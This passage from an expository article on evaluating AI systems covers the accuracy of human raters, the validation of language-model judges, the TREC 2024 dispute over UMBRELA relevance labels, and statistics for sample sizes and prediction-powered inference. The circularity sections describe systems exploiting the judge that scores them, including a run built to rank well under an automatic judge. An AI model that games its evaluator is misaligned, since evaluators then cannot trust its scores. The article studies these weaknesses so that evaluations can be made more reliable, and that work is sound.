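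The method also changed the ranking. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness, well below the two models' 0.92 and 0.93. When raters judged one sentence at a time, the physicians' answers scored 0.99 and ranked first. These answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length for quality. This is plausible, and it would be another effect of style on judgements of fact. But without known answers, it's also possible that raters were right to mark down some short answers for omissions, which they couldn't see when judging single sentences.

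Rating up to six sentences took an average of 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the answer as a whole. Rating three sentences took about half as long as rating six and gave similar scores, with a correlation above 0.8. Rating three is reasonable for comparing systems, but not for deciding whether one answer is safe. If an eight-sentence answer contains one wrong dose, a random sample of three sentences will miss it five times out of eight.

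### What makes ratings more accurate

Some ways of improving human rating are better supported than others. Supporters of human rating can argue that many of these raters were untrained or in a hurry, and that a careful evaluation would train raters, assign several to each answer, test them with hidden items and give them the evidence.

None of these studies tested the same raters before and after training, so they can't show how much training helps. For *LFQA-E* (2024), a test of methods for evaluating long answers, ten annotators could start only after matching at least 90% of the researchers' verdicts on 35 practice items. A threshold like this keeps out people who have misunderstood the task, and the AIS protocol's rounds of practice and feedback do the same. But NIST also trained its assessors, and they still missed plain statements in short passages.

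A majority vote can correct one rater's slip, such as a skipped line, but not a bias that most raters share, such as the crowdworkers' trust in confident answers. In specialised fields, several raters may not give independent opinions. Huang and colleagues noticed in their pilot study that a second annotator with a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first. Someone who worked on training language models, for instance, was slower and less accurate with a report about how such models retrieve documents. Such deference makes agreement look better without making the verdicts more accurate.

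Hidden tests measure accuracy but don't necessarily improve it. The DeepFact specialists knew that their pay depended on such tests, and still got 39% of them wrong. The tests also have to check the skill the task requires. Hosking and colleagues' raters passed an attention check but missed most of the factual errors. A test set needs enough true claims as well as false ones. With only 23 true claims, an acceptance rate of 87% has a standard error of seven percentage points, so an evaluator can't tell a fair rater from a rather harsh one. If the set is large enough, the evaluator can at least correct for the raters' errors. For example, if raters find a mistake in 10% of a system's answers, and hidden tests show that they catch half of all mistakes and raise no false alarms, the true rate is about 20%.

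Giving raters the evidence has the strongest support. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, it raised accuracy by eight points when the assistant was right. In DeepFact's first audit, accuracy rose by almost 20 points, but raters also saw the verifier's verdicts. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, people gave the most weight to the evidence, whether or not the AI also explained its verdict. When the evidence appeared beside the verdict, they also looked at sources much more than people usually do when given only links.

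When a separate verifier chooses the evidence, it is less likely than the system under test to leave out whatever contradicts the answer, but it can miss the same things as the rater. In DeepFact's first audit, the verifier and the specialists were both wrong on 16 of the 143 hidden claims, and the specialists corrected none of them.

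## What agreement with human ratings proves

Researchers who validate an automatic judge usually report how closely its scores for a set of systems correlate with human scores. The correlation applies to those systems, questions and raters. Anyone who then uses the judge in place of human raters assumes it will do as well on other systems, which are often newer and closer to one another in quality. Whether a high correlation justifies that assumption depends on what produced the correlation.

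### How one weak system can produce a high correlation

Suppose people and a judge each score five systems out of 100.

| System | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| P | 76 | 72 |
| Q | 74 | 76 |
| R | 72 | 70 |
| S | 70 | 74 |
| T | 30 | 30 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99 across all five systems but exactly 0 without T. The judge correctly rates T much worse than the other four, a difference anyone would notice after reading a few answers, but it ranks those four no better than chance. Kendall's tau makes this problem easier to spot because it counts every pair of systems equally, however far apart their scores are. It is 0.4 with T and 0 without.

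A few very poor systems can inflate a metric's correlation with human ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the results of a 2019 machine translation competition in which 22 systems translated from English into German. The automatic metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across all 22 systems, but −0.01 when the two systems that were much worse than the others were removed. The correlation for BLEU, an older measure of word overlap, fell only from 0.97 to 0.81.

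To find such outliers, Mathur and colleagues use the median instead of the mean. They compute

*z* = (*s* − median) / MAD,

where *s* is a system's human score and MAD is 1.483 times the median distance from the median. They treat a system as an outlier if *z* is above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the invented table, the median human score is 72 and the median distance from it is 2, so T has a *z* of about −14. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, T would be only 1.8 standard deviations below average, because its own low score pulls the mean down and inflates the standard deviation.

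Dropping outliers isn't always right, though. For translation from Gujarati into English, YiSi-2's correlation with human ratings was −0.57 across all eleven systems and 0.82 without one weak system that it had overrated. A metric that badly misjudges one system has a fault, so researchers should report both figures. The 0.96 that Bohnet and colleagues found for AutoAIS stays about as high without their weakest system, but the 0.45 for exact match does not.

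A similar problem arises when researchers test a metric by whether it can tell good answers from irrelevant ones. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) scored five small language models' answers to 11,528 questions from a Reddit forum against the replies posted there. A measure of similarity in meaning separated real answers from answers to a different question by about two standard deviations, but it separated any two models by less than 0.1. Another metric seemed to separate the models by up to 0.63 standard deviations, but adjusting for answer length reduced this to 0.09. Three LLM judges also found little difference between the five models, so the models may be about equally good. Still, a metric that can recognise an irrelevant answer may not help in choosing between two decent systems.

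### The dispute over TREC's 2024 labels

The best-known argument about what a correlation proves concerns search results. In one part of TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, systems received 301 questions and returned 100 passages for each, ranked by relevance. Scoring these lists required grading the passages for relevance.

In November 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues compared four ways of grading passages. In the first, assessors graded them by hand. In the second, they were all graded by UMBRELA, a program that prompts a language model to grade each passage on a four-point scale. It is an open-source version of a tool Microsoft developed for its search engine Bing. In the other two, UMBRELA filtered the passages before assessors saw them, or assessors edited UMBRELA's grades. A measure called NDCG then turns the grades into a score for each system. It adds up the grades,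 giving less weight to passages lower down the list, and divides the total by the highest possible total, so a perfect list scores 1.

Kendall's tau between the fully automatic and fully manual system rankings was 0.89. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's grades can replace manual ones for measuring how well whole systems perform. The two mixed methods came no closer to the manual ranking than UMBRELA did alone, so the researchers saw no obvious benefit in paying for them.

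A month later, Clarke and Dietz (2024) rejected this conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, pointing out that the evidence wasn't much stronger than before. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, a 2023 paper that sets out positions for and against automatic labels, had already reported a tau of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 on an earlier TREC track. That was almost the same as the tau behind the conclusion they rejected, but the 2023 paper argued against giving up human assessment.

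To see what the number means, suppose that people and a program put a share *s* of all pairs of systems in opposite orders. If there are no ties, they order the rest the same way, so τ = (1 − *s*) − *s*, and

*s* = (1 − τ) / 2.

A tau of 0.89 means that 5.5% of the pairs are swapped. The track had 75 runs (sets of results that teams submitted), which form 2,775 pairs, so the human and UMBRELA rankings order roughly 150 of them differently.

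These disagreements were concentrated among the best runs. When Clarke and Dietz left out the 15 weakest runs, tau fell only to 0.84, which means 8% of pairs were swapped. Among the 20 best runs, tau was 0.51, with 24.5% of pairs swapped. Pairs among these 20 runs make up only 7% of all pairs but about 30% of the swaps. People ranked UMBRELA's top run fifth, and UMBRELA ranked the people's top run sixth.

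This matters because researchers usually want to show that a new method beats the best existing ones. If they used UMBRELA for that, it would order about one in four pairs of top systems differently from human grades. A developer who only wants to know whether a system is in the better or worse half would have far fewer problems. Upadhyay and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable for rough comparisons, but a single tau for all 75 runs can't support it for close ones.

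### Circularity: when a system contains its own judge

Clarke and Dietz's second objection would apply even if the 0.89 had been a perfect 1. Grading passages by relevance is the same task as ranking them by relevance, so a developer can build a judge such as UMBRELA into a search system and use it to order the results. If an evaluator then scores the system with the same judge, the judge is grading a ranking it produced.

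Suppose a judge calls six passages relevant to the Boston Tea Party question, but people would accept only four. One system uses the judge to choose its top five results, so the judge gives it five out of five, though people would accept only three or four. A second system finds the four good passages by another method and adds one that both the judge and people reject, so both give it four out of five. The judge ranks the first system higher, but people find the second at least as good. For the same reason, AutoAIS overrated the systems that had used it to choose their evidence.

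To test how much damage this could do, Clarke and Dietz re-sorted the passages in every submitted run by UMBRELA's grades, keeping passages with the same grade in their original order. They then scored the re-sorted runs twice, once with UMBRELA's grades and once with human grades.

| Runs compared | As submitted: τ | Swapped pairs | Re-sorted: τ | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | 5.5% | – | – |
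| Best 60 | 0.84 | 8% | 0.63 | 18.5% |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 24.5% | 0.44 | 28% |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 22% | 0.49 | 25.5% |
| Best 10 | – | – | 0.38 | 31% |
| Best 5 | – | – | −0.40 | 70% |

Re-sorting also improved the runs according to people's grades, so a developer has a good reason to do it. But UMBRELA could no longer measure the result. Each list was already in the order of UMBRELA's own grades, so its score depended only on which passages the run had retrieved. Twelve runs scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people's grades.

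The tau of −0.40 among the top five runs is the most striking figure, but it is the weakest evidence of circularity. Five runs form only ten pairs, of which seven were swapped, and a random order would produce a tau this low about 24% of the time. There is also no tau for the top five runs as submitted, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from re-sorting. For the best 20 runs, which have both figures, tau fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. The fall from 0.84 to 0.63 among the best 60 and the inflated scores are much better evidence.

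Even the fall to 0.63 may have a second cause. Runs that all use the same last step become more alike, and similar systems are harder for any judge to rank. Researchers could separate the two effects by scoring the re-sorted runs with a judge that none of the runs had used.

Clarke and Dietz also built a run to suit an automatic judge and entered it in the 2024 track. It ranked 5th under UMBRELA's judgments but 28th under human judgments.

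A system can benefit without containing the same judge. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested Google's Gemini models as judges on questions from TREC's 2019 and 2020 tracks. They compared 14 systems. One was a simple keyword search, and seven used language models, mostly models other than Gemini, to sort search results. The other six were artificial rankings created directly from the human grades, one in perfect order and five with deliberate errors.

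On the 2019 questions, people's grades gave the perfect ranking 0.892 and the best language-model system 0.747. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave them 0.864 and 0.947. Tau between the judge and people was only 0.08 for all 14 rankings, which means that 42 of the 91 pairs were swapped. The published scores show where the swaps occurred:

| Pairs | Number | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two language-model systems | 21 | 2 |
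| Two rankings made from human grades | 15 | 3 |
| One of each | 42 | 37 |
| Keyword search and any other | 13 | 0 |

If Balog and colleagues had compared only the language-model systems, tau would have been 0.81, and the judge would have seemed reliable. Its problem appeared only when they compared two kinds of system. A judge validated on one kind of search system may therefore underrate a new kind.

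The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, however. The artificial rankings came from the same human grades that Balog and colleagues used to score them, so the human side of the comparison was circular too. If an assessor had wrongly graded a passage as highly relevant, the perfect ranking would have put it near the top, and the scoring would have counted that as correct. With grades from a new group of assessors, that ranking would presumably have scored below 0.892. It might still have scored higher than the language-model systems, but the study can't show by how much.

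Balog and colleagues also looked for a bias towards text written by language models, which other studies had reported, and found none. They had a Gemini model rewrite the passages and scored the perfect ranking again. The judge's scores changed by less than two points, and neither change was statistically significant.

A judge can also underrate systems that are better than it is. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from Ian Soboroff, a researcher at NIST, that a model that writes the labels becomes "a ceiling on performance". Suppose a passage gives the date of Lenin's death only indirectly, and a new system works it out but the judge can't. The judge will grade the passage as irrelevant, and the new system will get no credit for finding it. Human assessors also set a ceiling, because they overlook evidence too, but they can change a verdict after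 someone explains the reasoning to them. When an evaluation uses only automatic grades, there is nobody to notice the mistake.

### What supporters of automatic labels can answer

Assessors graded passages by hand for only 27 of the 301 questions, and Clarke and Dietz admit that some of the disagreement among the top runs could be noise. Suppose one system is really two points better than another, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions. Over 27 questions, the average difference has a standard error of 20 / √27, or about 3.8 points, so the human ranking would put the two systems in the wrong order about 30% of the time. When UMBRELA disagrees with the human ranking of such a pair, the human ranking may be wrong.

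This doesn't fully explain the low tau. If both rankings use the same 27 questions, an unlucky choice of questions affects both in the same way and shouldn't make them disagree. The rest of the disagreement comes from differences between the grades themselves, which may be partly random and partly systematic. Using more questions would average out random errors but not a systematic difference, such as people's stricter standard for relevance.

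The top runs were also close together in quality, and any imperfect measure ranks close systems less reliably than distant ones. Mathur and colleagues found that such comparisons can be unstable. In German-to-English translation, BLEU's scores correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 for those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups share three systems. They concluded that a competition with 10 to 15 systems is too small to show whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve.

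A fairer test of UMBRELA would have a second group of assessors grade the same passages. If the two groups' rankings of the best 20 runs also had a tau of about 0.5, UMBRELA would be doing as well as another group of people, whereas a tau of 0.8 would mean it was doing much worse. The 0.51 is a good reason not to rely on automatic grades for close comparisons, but Clarke and Dietz don't report how well two groups of assessors agree, so it doesn't prove that human grades would be reliable enough either.

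The 2024 questions were new, so the language model couldn't have seen the human grades in training, which Clarke and Dietz count in the study's favour. Supporters can also point to good results elsewhere. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) collected 42 sets of automatic grades from different models and prompts, and many ranked the systems in much the same order but differed in how high they scored them. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports a tau of 0.90 to 0.93 on two collections, meaning that 3.5% to 5% of pairs were swapped. The automatic rankings of search systems at TREC 2025 did about as well. These results make it unlikely that the 0.89 was a fluke, but they cover whole sets of systems, so they don't answer the objections about top systems and circularity.

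The most convincing reply, made by Balog and colleagues, is that researchers should use model judges to get more out of assessors' limited time, not to replace assessors. Microsoft does roughly this at Bing, where it has used language models to grade search results alongside expert human labellers since late 2022 and regularly checks the models' grades against those of trained assessors. In another method, people judge only the passages the model is unsure about. This saves a lot of work, but evaluators still have to check some of the model's confident verdicts, because those can also be wrong.

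Upadhyay and colleagues found that mixed methods brought no improvement, but their comparison couldn't test the main reason to keep people involved, which is to notice when a later system has learned to exploit the judge. They measured whether human help brought the 2024 ranking closer to the manual one, and most of the systems in that ranking hadn't learned to exploit the judge. Their assessors also edited grades they had already seen, which may have made them less likely to disagree.

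### When the human ratings disagree

Human ratings contain errors, so even an ideal judge wouldn't match them perfectly. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) makes this point and adds that nobody knows exactly how high an ideal metric could score. A simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose two groups of raters score the same outputs, their errors are random and independent, and the correlation between their average scores is ρ. A judge that measured true quality exactly would then correlate at √ρ with either group. If ρ is 0.64, the best possible correlation is 0.8.

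In this model, the ideal judge agrees with each group more closely than the groups agree with each other, because only the groups' ratings contain errors. A judge that agrees with people more closely than they agree with each other therefore isn't necessarily better than people at the task, and it may still have a lot of room for improvement.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found a case like this in *The Alien Space of Science*. They had an AI system turn research ideas into reports and used GPT-5.5 to choose the better of two reports. To check the judge, they recruited 50 people with a graduate degree and a background in computer science or AI, and had five of them compare each of ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 matched the experts' majority choice on eight of the ten pairs.

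Part of this lead comes from how agreement is calculated. If experts split four to one on a pair, two of them picked at random agree 60% of the time, but a judge that sides with the majority agrees with 80% of them. With five experts per pair and 58% agreement between them, a judge that always matched the majority would have agreed with individual experts 72% to 78% of the time, depending on how the votes split. GPT-5.5's 68% is not far below this limit.

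The sample is small, though. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may not agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. The result also measures agreement on preferences. If experts and the judge both favour confident writing, as many raters do, they can agree and still miss the same factual errors.

Sometimes people disagree because more than one verdict is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show how this can make a good judge look bad. Take the list of Netflix's Marvel series that leaves out *The Defenders* because it is a miniseries. Suppose 20% of raters think it is clearly correct, 30% think it is clearly incorrect, and 50% think that either verdict is reasonable. If raters have to choose one, the share who answer "correct" is

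0.2 + 0.5*q*,

where *q* is the probability that someone who finds both verdicts reasonable chooses "correct". If *q* is 0.8, 60% of raters answer "correct", and if *q* is 0.2, only 30% do. The majority verdict changes even though nobody's opinion of the list has changed. In the second case, a judge that accepts the list counts as wrong, although 70% of raters consider its verdict reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore suggest letting raters select every verdict they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for when to use it. They compared five commercial language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge that looked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for more than one reasonable verdict. People disagree about toxicity more than about most facts, so the effect is probably smaller for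 factual questions such as who voices Marge Simpson. It could be large when raters judge whether a long answer is complete or helpful.

### What a validation has to show

A validation should use questions like those the judge will face later. A judge may do well on short factual questions because it already knows the answers, which is weak evidence that it will grade answers to specialised questions well. If the questions and human grades are public, the judge may have seen them in training. Dietz and colleagues recommend regularly collecting human grades for new questions and keeping some of the questions secret. A drop in agreement on the new questions would suggest that the judge had memorised some of the old ones.

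The systems used for validation should also resemble the systems being evaluated, both in how they work and in how close they are in quality. Evaluators who want to compare the five best systems should report how often the judge agrees with people about systems of that standard. Adding twenty weak systems would raise the correlation without making the comparison more reliable. If some of the new systems work differently from the others, the validation should include pairs with one system of each kind, because Gemini failed on such pairs.

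Evaluators also have to test the judge at the level where they will use it. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), UMBRELA's kappa with TREC's assessors on individual passages was only 0.42 to 0.50 across five years of data, even with just two grades. That may be enough to rank systems, but not to remove irrelevant passages one by one.

The judge may also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked language models to highlight the text relevant to each query in Wikipedia articles that people had already highlighted. The models often chose different text than people had, especially when only a short passage in a long article was relevant. Someone who wants a judge to find evidence, as well as decide whether an article is relevant, would have to test it on both tasks.

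Validating automatic grades with one score doesn't validate them with another, even when the questions, systems and grades are all the same. *NormasTCU* (2026) compared human and automatic grades for documents in a specialised field. The automatic grades were good enough to rank search systems with NDCG and with a score based on how high the first relevant document appears, but not with scores that count the relevant documents among the first ten results.

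Finally, a validation goes out of date because developers adopt the judge or train their systems on its scores, and its provider may change the model or withdraw it. Dietz and colleagues accept automatic judges in research only if someone has recently checked them against people and confirmed that they haven't influenced the systems under test. One precaution is to use different models for writing answers and judging them. Valence, a company that offers AI coaching at work, does this because its judge had given inflated scores, and it also calibrates the judge against human ratings. Using different models reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since they learn from much of the same text.

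For search research, Dietz and colleagues propose a yearly competition with new questions and new human grades. Some teams would enter search systems, others would enter judges, and others would alter documents to try to fool both. Researchers could then use the best judge until the next round.

Dietz and colleagues would like the winning judge to be open source so that everyone can use it and reproduce the results, but they also advise organisers to keep its model and prompt secret so that developers can't adapt their systems to it. They don't resolve this conflict. One way to serve both aims is to publish the judge for everyday development and have people grade the systems in the final comparison. Developers could still adapt to the judge during the year, but this would improve their final ranking only if people also found the results better.

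## How many human ratings are needed

Validating a judge, checking gold labels and choosing between close systems all require human ratings. The number needed depends mainly on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect.

### The error in one score

Suppose that a system gives acceptable answers to a share *p* of all the questions people might ask. Its answer to a randomly drawn question scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so the score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

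SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

One system that Bohnet and colleagues tested scored 65.5% on 1,000 questions. Its standard error is √(0.655 × 0.345 / 1,000) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, which matches the figure they published. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 62.6% to 68.4%. Raters would have to judge answers to 4,000 questions to halve the interval's width.

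In this formula, *n* is the number of questions, not verdicts. Five raters judged each answer, but treating their 5,000 verdicts as independent would wrongly reduce the standard error to 0.7 points. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for groups of related results tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage.

An evaluator who can afford 5,000 ratings could instead have one rater judge each of 5,000 answers. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, separate the variance between answers, σ_f², from the variance between raters who judge the same answer, σ_a². With *k* raters for each of *n* answers, the average rating has a variance of

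(σ_f² + σ_a²/*k*) / *n*.

When crowdworkers judged whether systems had answered search queries correctly, the two variances were 0.15 and 0.14. With these values, the standard error is 1.3 points with five raters for each of 1,000 answers, and 0.8 points with one rater for each of 5,000.

Spreading ratings thinly over many answers gives a more precise average, but that average may be less accurate. If 80% of the answers are right and each rater makes a mistake 10% of the time, single verdicts will on average mark 74% of answers as right, while majority verdicts from five independent raters will mark 79.5%. More raters per answer may also help when people judge by different standards. For one set of toxicity ratings, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis accounted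 for how raters behave across items.

At TREC 2024, systems could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence. Thakur and colleagues had assessors read only the first passage cited, so that the budget could cover more topics.

### Telling two systems apart

Suppose one system passes on 66% of questions and another on 64%. If each answers its own set of *n* questions, the variances add up, and the standard error of the difference is

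√((0.66 × 0.34 + 0.64 × 0.36) / *n*).

With 1,000 questions per system, the standard error of the gap is 2.1 points, slightly more than the gap itself. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to keep the risk of missing it by chance to 20%. For a gap of this size, that requires about 8,900 questions per system.

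Far fewer are enough if both systems answer the same questions. When a sample happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap stays roughly the same. Only questions on which one system passes and the other fails affect the difference. If these make up a share *d* of the test and the gap is δ, the standard error is

√((*d* − δ²) / *n*).

| Comparison | Questions | Answers to rate |
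|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each system | 8,900 per system | 17,800 |
| Same questions, verdicts differ on 20% | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| Same questions, verdicts differ on 10% | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Bohnet and colleagues seem not to have paired the verdicts by question in their significance tests. They compared a system that scored 65.5% with one that scored 55.6% and reported a gap of 4.55 standard errors, exactly what the formula for separate questions gives. Pairing wouldn't change the conclusion about a gap that large, but it could matter for a smaller one. Another of their systems scored 63.3%, 2.2 points behind the first. That gap is about one standard error by the same formula, but with pairing it would be 2.2 standard errors if the two systems' verdicts differ on 10% of the questions. The ratings are public, so other researchers can check how often the verdicts differ.

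Many published rankings depend on gaps that could be due to chance. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't statistically significant.

Raters can also judge several answers to each question, since a model may answer differently each time. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, adding a second answer to every question reduces the variance by a third. Raters could instead use the same effort to judge one answer to each of twice as many questions, which would reduce the variance by half.

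### What the ratings cost

The number of verdicts is the number of questions times the number of raters times the number of systems. That comes to 80,000 for the 16 rated systems in Bohnet and colleagues' tables of design variants, and 95,000 with three further systems included. At 73 seconds each, the average for experienced raters in Rashkin and colleagues' study, 95,000 verdicts would take about 1,900 hours. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models, calls for two ratings of each of 7,200 responses from 12 systems. At 25 ratings an hour, that takes 576 hours, or 48 per system.

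Gold labels cost a fixed amount *F*, plus a small amount *a* to score each system. If human rating costs *h* per system, the two methods cost the same for *F* / (*h* − *a*) systems. For example, using invented prices, if a test has 1,000 questions and five raters judge each answer at $0.50 per verdict, *h* is $2,500. If collecting and checking the labels costs $20 per question, *F* is $20,000. If a program then scores each system for $20, the two methods cost the same at 20,000 / 2,480, or about 8.1 systems, so labels are cheaper for nine or more. If people also rate 200 of each system's answers to check the labels, each system costs another $500, and labels are cheaper only for eleven or more.

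Working times from real studies give similar numbers. At 73 seconds each, five ratings of an answer take about six minutes. The students who labelled evidence for BrowseComp-Plus spent 24 minutes per question, about as long as it would take to rate answers from four systems. The financial professionals in Krumdick and colleagues' study needed an hour to write a question and its reference answer, about as long as it would take to rate answers from ten systems. The comparison is rough, because answers to such difficult questions would take longer to rate, so labelling would save time with fewer systems.

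Chaganty and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.40 to check each answer against up to ten paragraphs. They note that this would cost much less if systems indicated which passage they had used, as attributed systems do. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) paid crowdworkers about $500 to mark errors in 1,000 short texts, such as weather forecasts written from data. OpenAI's o3-mini did the same job for $3.60. Experts cost far more than crowdworkers. Hwang and colleagues paid experts about $8 for each report they read.

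Adding a system later can mean collecting new ratings for the systems already tested. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, warns that a new group of experts would produce different numbers, and that the organisers may lose access to the original experts. They might then have to repeat the whole study to include a newer model.

### Correcting many automatic scores with a few ratings

Automatic scores cost little, so an evaluator can collect them for every answer and have people rate a random sample. Suppose an automatic judge accepts 70% of a system's 10,000 answers. People rate a random 200 of them and accept 70%, but the judge accepts 74% of the same 200. The sample probably contains a slightly higher share of good answers than the full set, so the human score of 70% is probably a little too high.

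Chaganty and colleagues adjust for this with a control variate, a standard tool in statistical simulation. Let *ȳ* be the average human rating in the sample, *ḡ* the average automatic score in the sample, and *G* the average automatic score over all answers. The corrected estimate is

*μ̂* = *ȳ* − α(*ḡ* − *G*).

In a random sample, *ḡ* equals *G* on average, so the correction averages zero. It introduces no bias for any fixed α, even if the judge is poor. When automatic scores are so plentiful that *G* is practically exact, the variance of the estimate is

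(σ_y² − 2α Cov(*y*, *g*) + α²σ_g²) / *n*,

where σ_y² and σ_g² are the variances of the human and automatic scores. This is smallest when α = Cov(*y*, *g*) / σ_g². Substituting this value, and writing *r* for the correlation Cov(*y*, *g*) / (σ_yσ_g), gives

σ_y²(1 − *r*²) / *n*.

An estimate from human ratings alone has a variance of σ_y² / *n*, so adding the automatic scores multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*². If *r* is 0.7 in the example, α is also about 0.7, and the estimate becomes 70 − 0.7 × 4 = 67.2%. The standard error falls from 3.2 to 2.3 points, the same reduction as increasing the number of human-rated answers from 200 to about 390.

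| Item-level correlation *r* | Ratings that do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |

The correlation in this formula is between human and automatic scores for individual answers from one system. AutoAIS's correlation of 0.96 is between system-level scores, so the thirteenfold reduction in human ratings it would suggest may not hold. A judge can get every system's average right and still be no better than chance at telling a system's good answers from its bad ones. A high automatic score for the sample would then not indicate that the sample was better than average. Chaganty and colleagues found that ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, correlated well with human ratings across systems but had a correlation of only 0.31 across the answers of one system.

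In Chaganty and colleagues' tests, the method reduced the number of ratings needed by only 7% to 13%, because the automatic metrics were weak and raters disagreed with each other. Even a metric that perfectly predicts the average opinion can't predict individual ratings exactly. With the variances of 0.15 and 0.14, its correlation with single ratings would be at most √(0.15 / 0.29), or 0.72, which would cut the number of ratings needed by about half. For summaries, relative disagreement fell to about a third when crowdworkers corrected the text instead of rating it on a scale, but Chaganty and colleagues point out that correcting text doesn't measure the same thing as rating it.

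### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It extends this kind of correction to other statistics, such as the coefficients of a regression. For an average score, the basic estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *gⱼ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *gᵢ*),

where the first sum covers *N* answers that only the judge has scored, and the second covers *n* answers that people have rated too. If the judge accepts 78% of the first group, and accepts 80% of the second where people accept 70%, the estimate is 78 − 10 = 68%. With a poor judge, this can be less precise than human ratings alone. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge's scores a weight that shrinks towards zero when they are uninformative, much like α in the control-variate method.

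With a limited number of automatic scores, *n* ratings do the work of

*n* / (1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*)),

where *N* now counts all the answers the judge has scored. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses this relationship to plan studies. Suppose an evaluator wants the precision of 200 human ratings and a pilot study suggests that *r*² is 0.7. With 2,000 automatic scores, 65 ratings are enough. The number can never fall below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60, so a further million automatic scores would save at most five more ratings.

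Divekar (2026) applied PPI to product search in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*. With human labels for 30 queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, and labelling 48 queries by hand instead of 30 would have reduced it about as much. The judgements cost $946, which is a lot to avoid labelling 18 queries. But Divekar found that 3,000 queries worked nearly as well as 60,000, and those would have cost about $47 at the same rate.

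Divekar ranked three versions of a live search system using 8,400 automatic judgements and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. The uncorrected automatic scores hadn't separated the versions. Tests with customers confirmed the ranking, and the top version raised daily sales by about 4%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example of a worse error. In simulated data, a new version of an interview coach gives feedback that is 1.5 points better out of 25 but shorter, and the judge favours longer feedback. The judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. After a correction based on 15 human ratings per version, the new version scores 1.43 points higher, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the human ratings was 0.83, high enough that many researchers would use its scores directly.

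In Arawjo's wider simulations with rating scales, false findings from uncorrected scores were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error. PPI kept the rate of false findings near the intended 5%. It multiplied the effective number of human ratings by about 1.5 when *r*² was 0.4 and 2.3 when it was 0.6, but barely increased it when *r*² was below 0.2. Arawjo recommends at least 30 ratings for each system or condition.

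*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that another correction, design-based supervised learning, usually did better than PPI but was less consistent across datasets. Researchers can also estimate how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers, then use those error rates to estimate the true score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this can work better than using human ratings alone, especially when the judge is accurate and the true score is near 50%.

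### A limit of twice the data

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that the saving has a ceiling when the judge is no better at its task than the system it judges. Let *b* be the share of the system's answers that are right, and *A* the share on which the judge's verdict is correct. If

0.5 ≤ *A* ≤ *b*,

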